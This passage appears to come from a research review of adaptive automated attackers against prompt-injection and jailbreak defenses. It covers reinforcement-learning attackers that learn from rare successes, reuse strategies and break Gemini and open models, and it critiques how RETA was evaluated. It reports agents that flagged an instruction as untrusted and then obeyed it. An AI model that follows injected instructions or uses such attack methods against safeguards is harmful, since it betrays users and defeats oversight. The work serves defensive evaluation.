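| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |

An attacker needs far more effort against Gemini 4 Argon than against Kimi K3, which is a real benefit. However, roughly doubling the number of queries raised the attacker's successes against Argon from 13 to 34 scenarios, so a result at 150 queries does not reliably predict what a more persistent attacker could do. The team tested the Gemini models without Google's extra safeguards and used harmless goals, so the figures do not measure how often an attacker could do damage in practice.

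The attacker's model mattered even more. Three earlier Gemini models never got past Argon within 150 queries, and the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did so in about 3% of scenarios. Argon succeeded in 13% when attacking itself. It also did better when it could reuse what it had learned in earlier scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to Argon fell from 34% when Argon had a fixed set of known strategies to 5% when the set started empty and grew with each success.

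This weakens the analogy with burglars. Advanced attacks are rare when they need rare skills, but here a language model supplies the skill, and anyone can run a better attacker once a better model is available. Deep and colleagues' automated attacker extracted all three secrets from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds, or about 100 attempts. A defense that makes attacks harder is worth having if its designers say how much harder, against which attacker, and as of what date.

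### Answers from 2026

Other researchers have since developed the re-test's reinforcement learning attack into a more general testing tool. The main difficulty is that a strong defense gives the attacker almost no successes to learn from. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping the attacking model exploring for longer and giving extra weight to its rare successes. It reports that, on 13 benchmarks, leading defenses against prompt injection remain vulnerable to an attacker who sees only outputs. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found that MetaSecAlign stopped nearly all fixed attacks but their trained attacker could still get through.

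Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained a jailbreak attacker that does not need to be adapted to each defense. It did considerably better than earlier methods, even against circuit breakers combined with a detector. They present it as a step toward a standard test for jailbreaks, as AutoAttack became for images.

The most detailed answer from designers of a defense is RETA, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They argue that earlier defenses check whether a text looks like an injection, and an attacker can reword the text so that it doesn't. RETA instead trains the agent to check, before every action, whether the action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change.

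He and colleagues also generate their training attacks with a trained attacker, but found that it soon repeated the same few tricks. Training the agent on these attacks raised the success rate of one unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. Similarly, in the ME-Net case, training against a weak attack had left an image classifier less robust. To avoid this, He and colleagues reward the attacker for strategies that earlier attacks don't explain.

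They ran six adaptive attacks on RETA, including the re-test's search method, and each succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. The average success rate was 2.92% on an agent built on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on one built on Llama 3.1. They also reported usefulness, the number of attack iterations and how several older defenses performed under the same attacks, so their test is far more thorough than most of those that Nasr and colleagues criticized.

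But the attacks were weak. He and colleagues chose 40 cases for each model in which the undefended agent was vulnerable, so a good attack should succeed in nearly all of them without a defense. Without one, the six attacks succeeded on average in only 32.1% of cases on Qwen and 14.2% on Llama. They missed most of the injections known to be possible, so their low success rates against RETA are weak evidence that it works. The strongest comparison is for the search attack on Qwen, whose success rate fell from 57.5% to 7.5% with RETA.

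Averaging over attacks also understates the risk. On Qwen, the 2.92% average represents seven successes in 240 attempts, three of them from the search attack. An attacker who tried all six methods would have broken between three and seven of the 40 cases (7.5% to 17.5%), depending on how much the successes overlap. In some of the failures that He and colleagues inspected, the agent correctly wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out anyway.

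*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a trained defense another way. It trains a separate attacker against each version of the model, with and without the defense, and lets each attacker build on its best earlier attempt for each case.

He and colleagues, like Nasr and colleagues, left out CaMeL and similar designs. They argue that current benchmarks do not allow a fair comparison, because a plan made in advance makes the injection irrelevant in some tasks and prevents the agent from doing the job in others. A fair test would need tasks in which the agent has to act on outside text to help the user.
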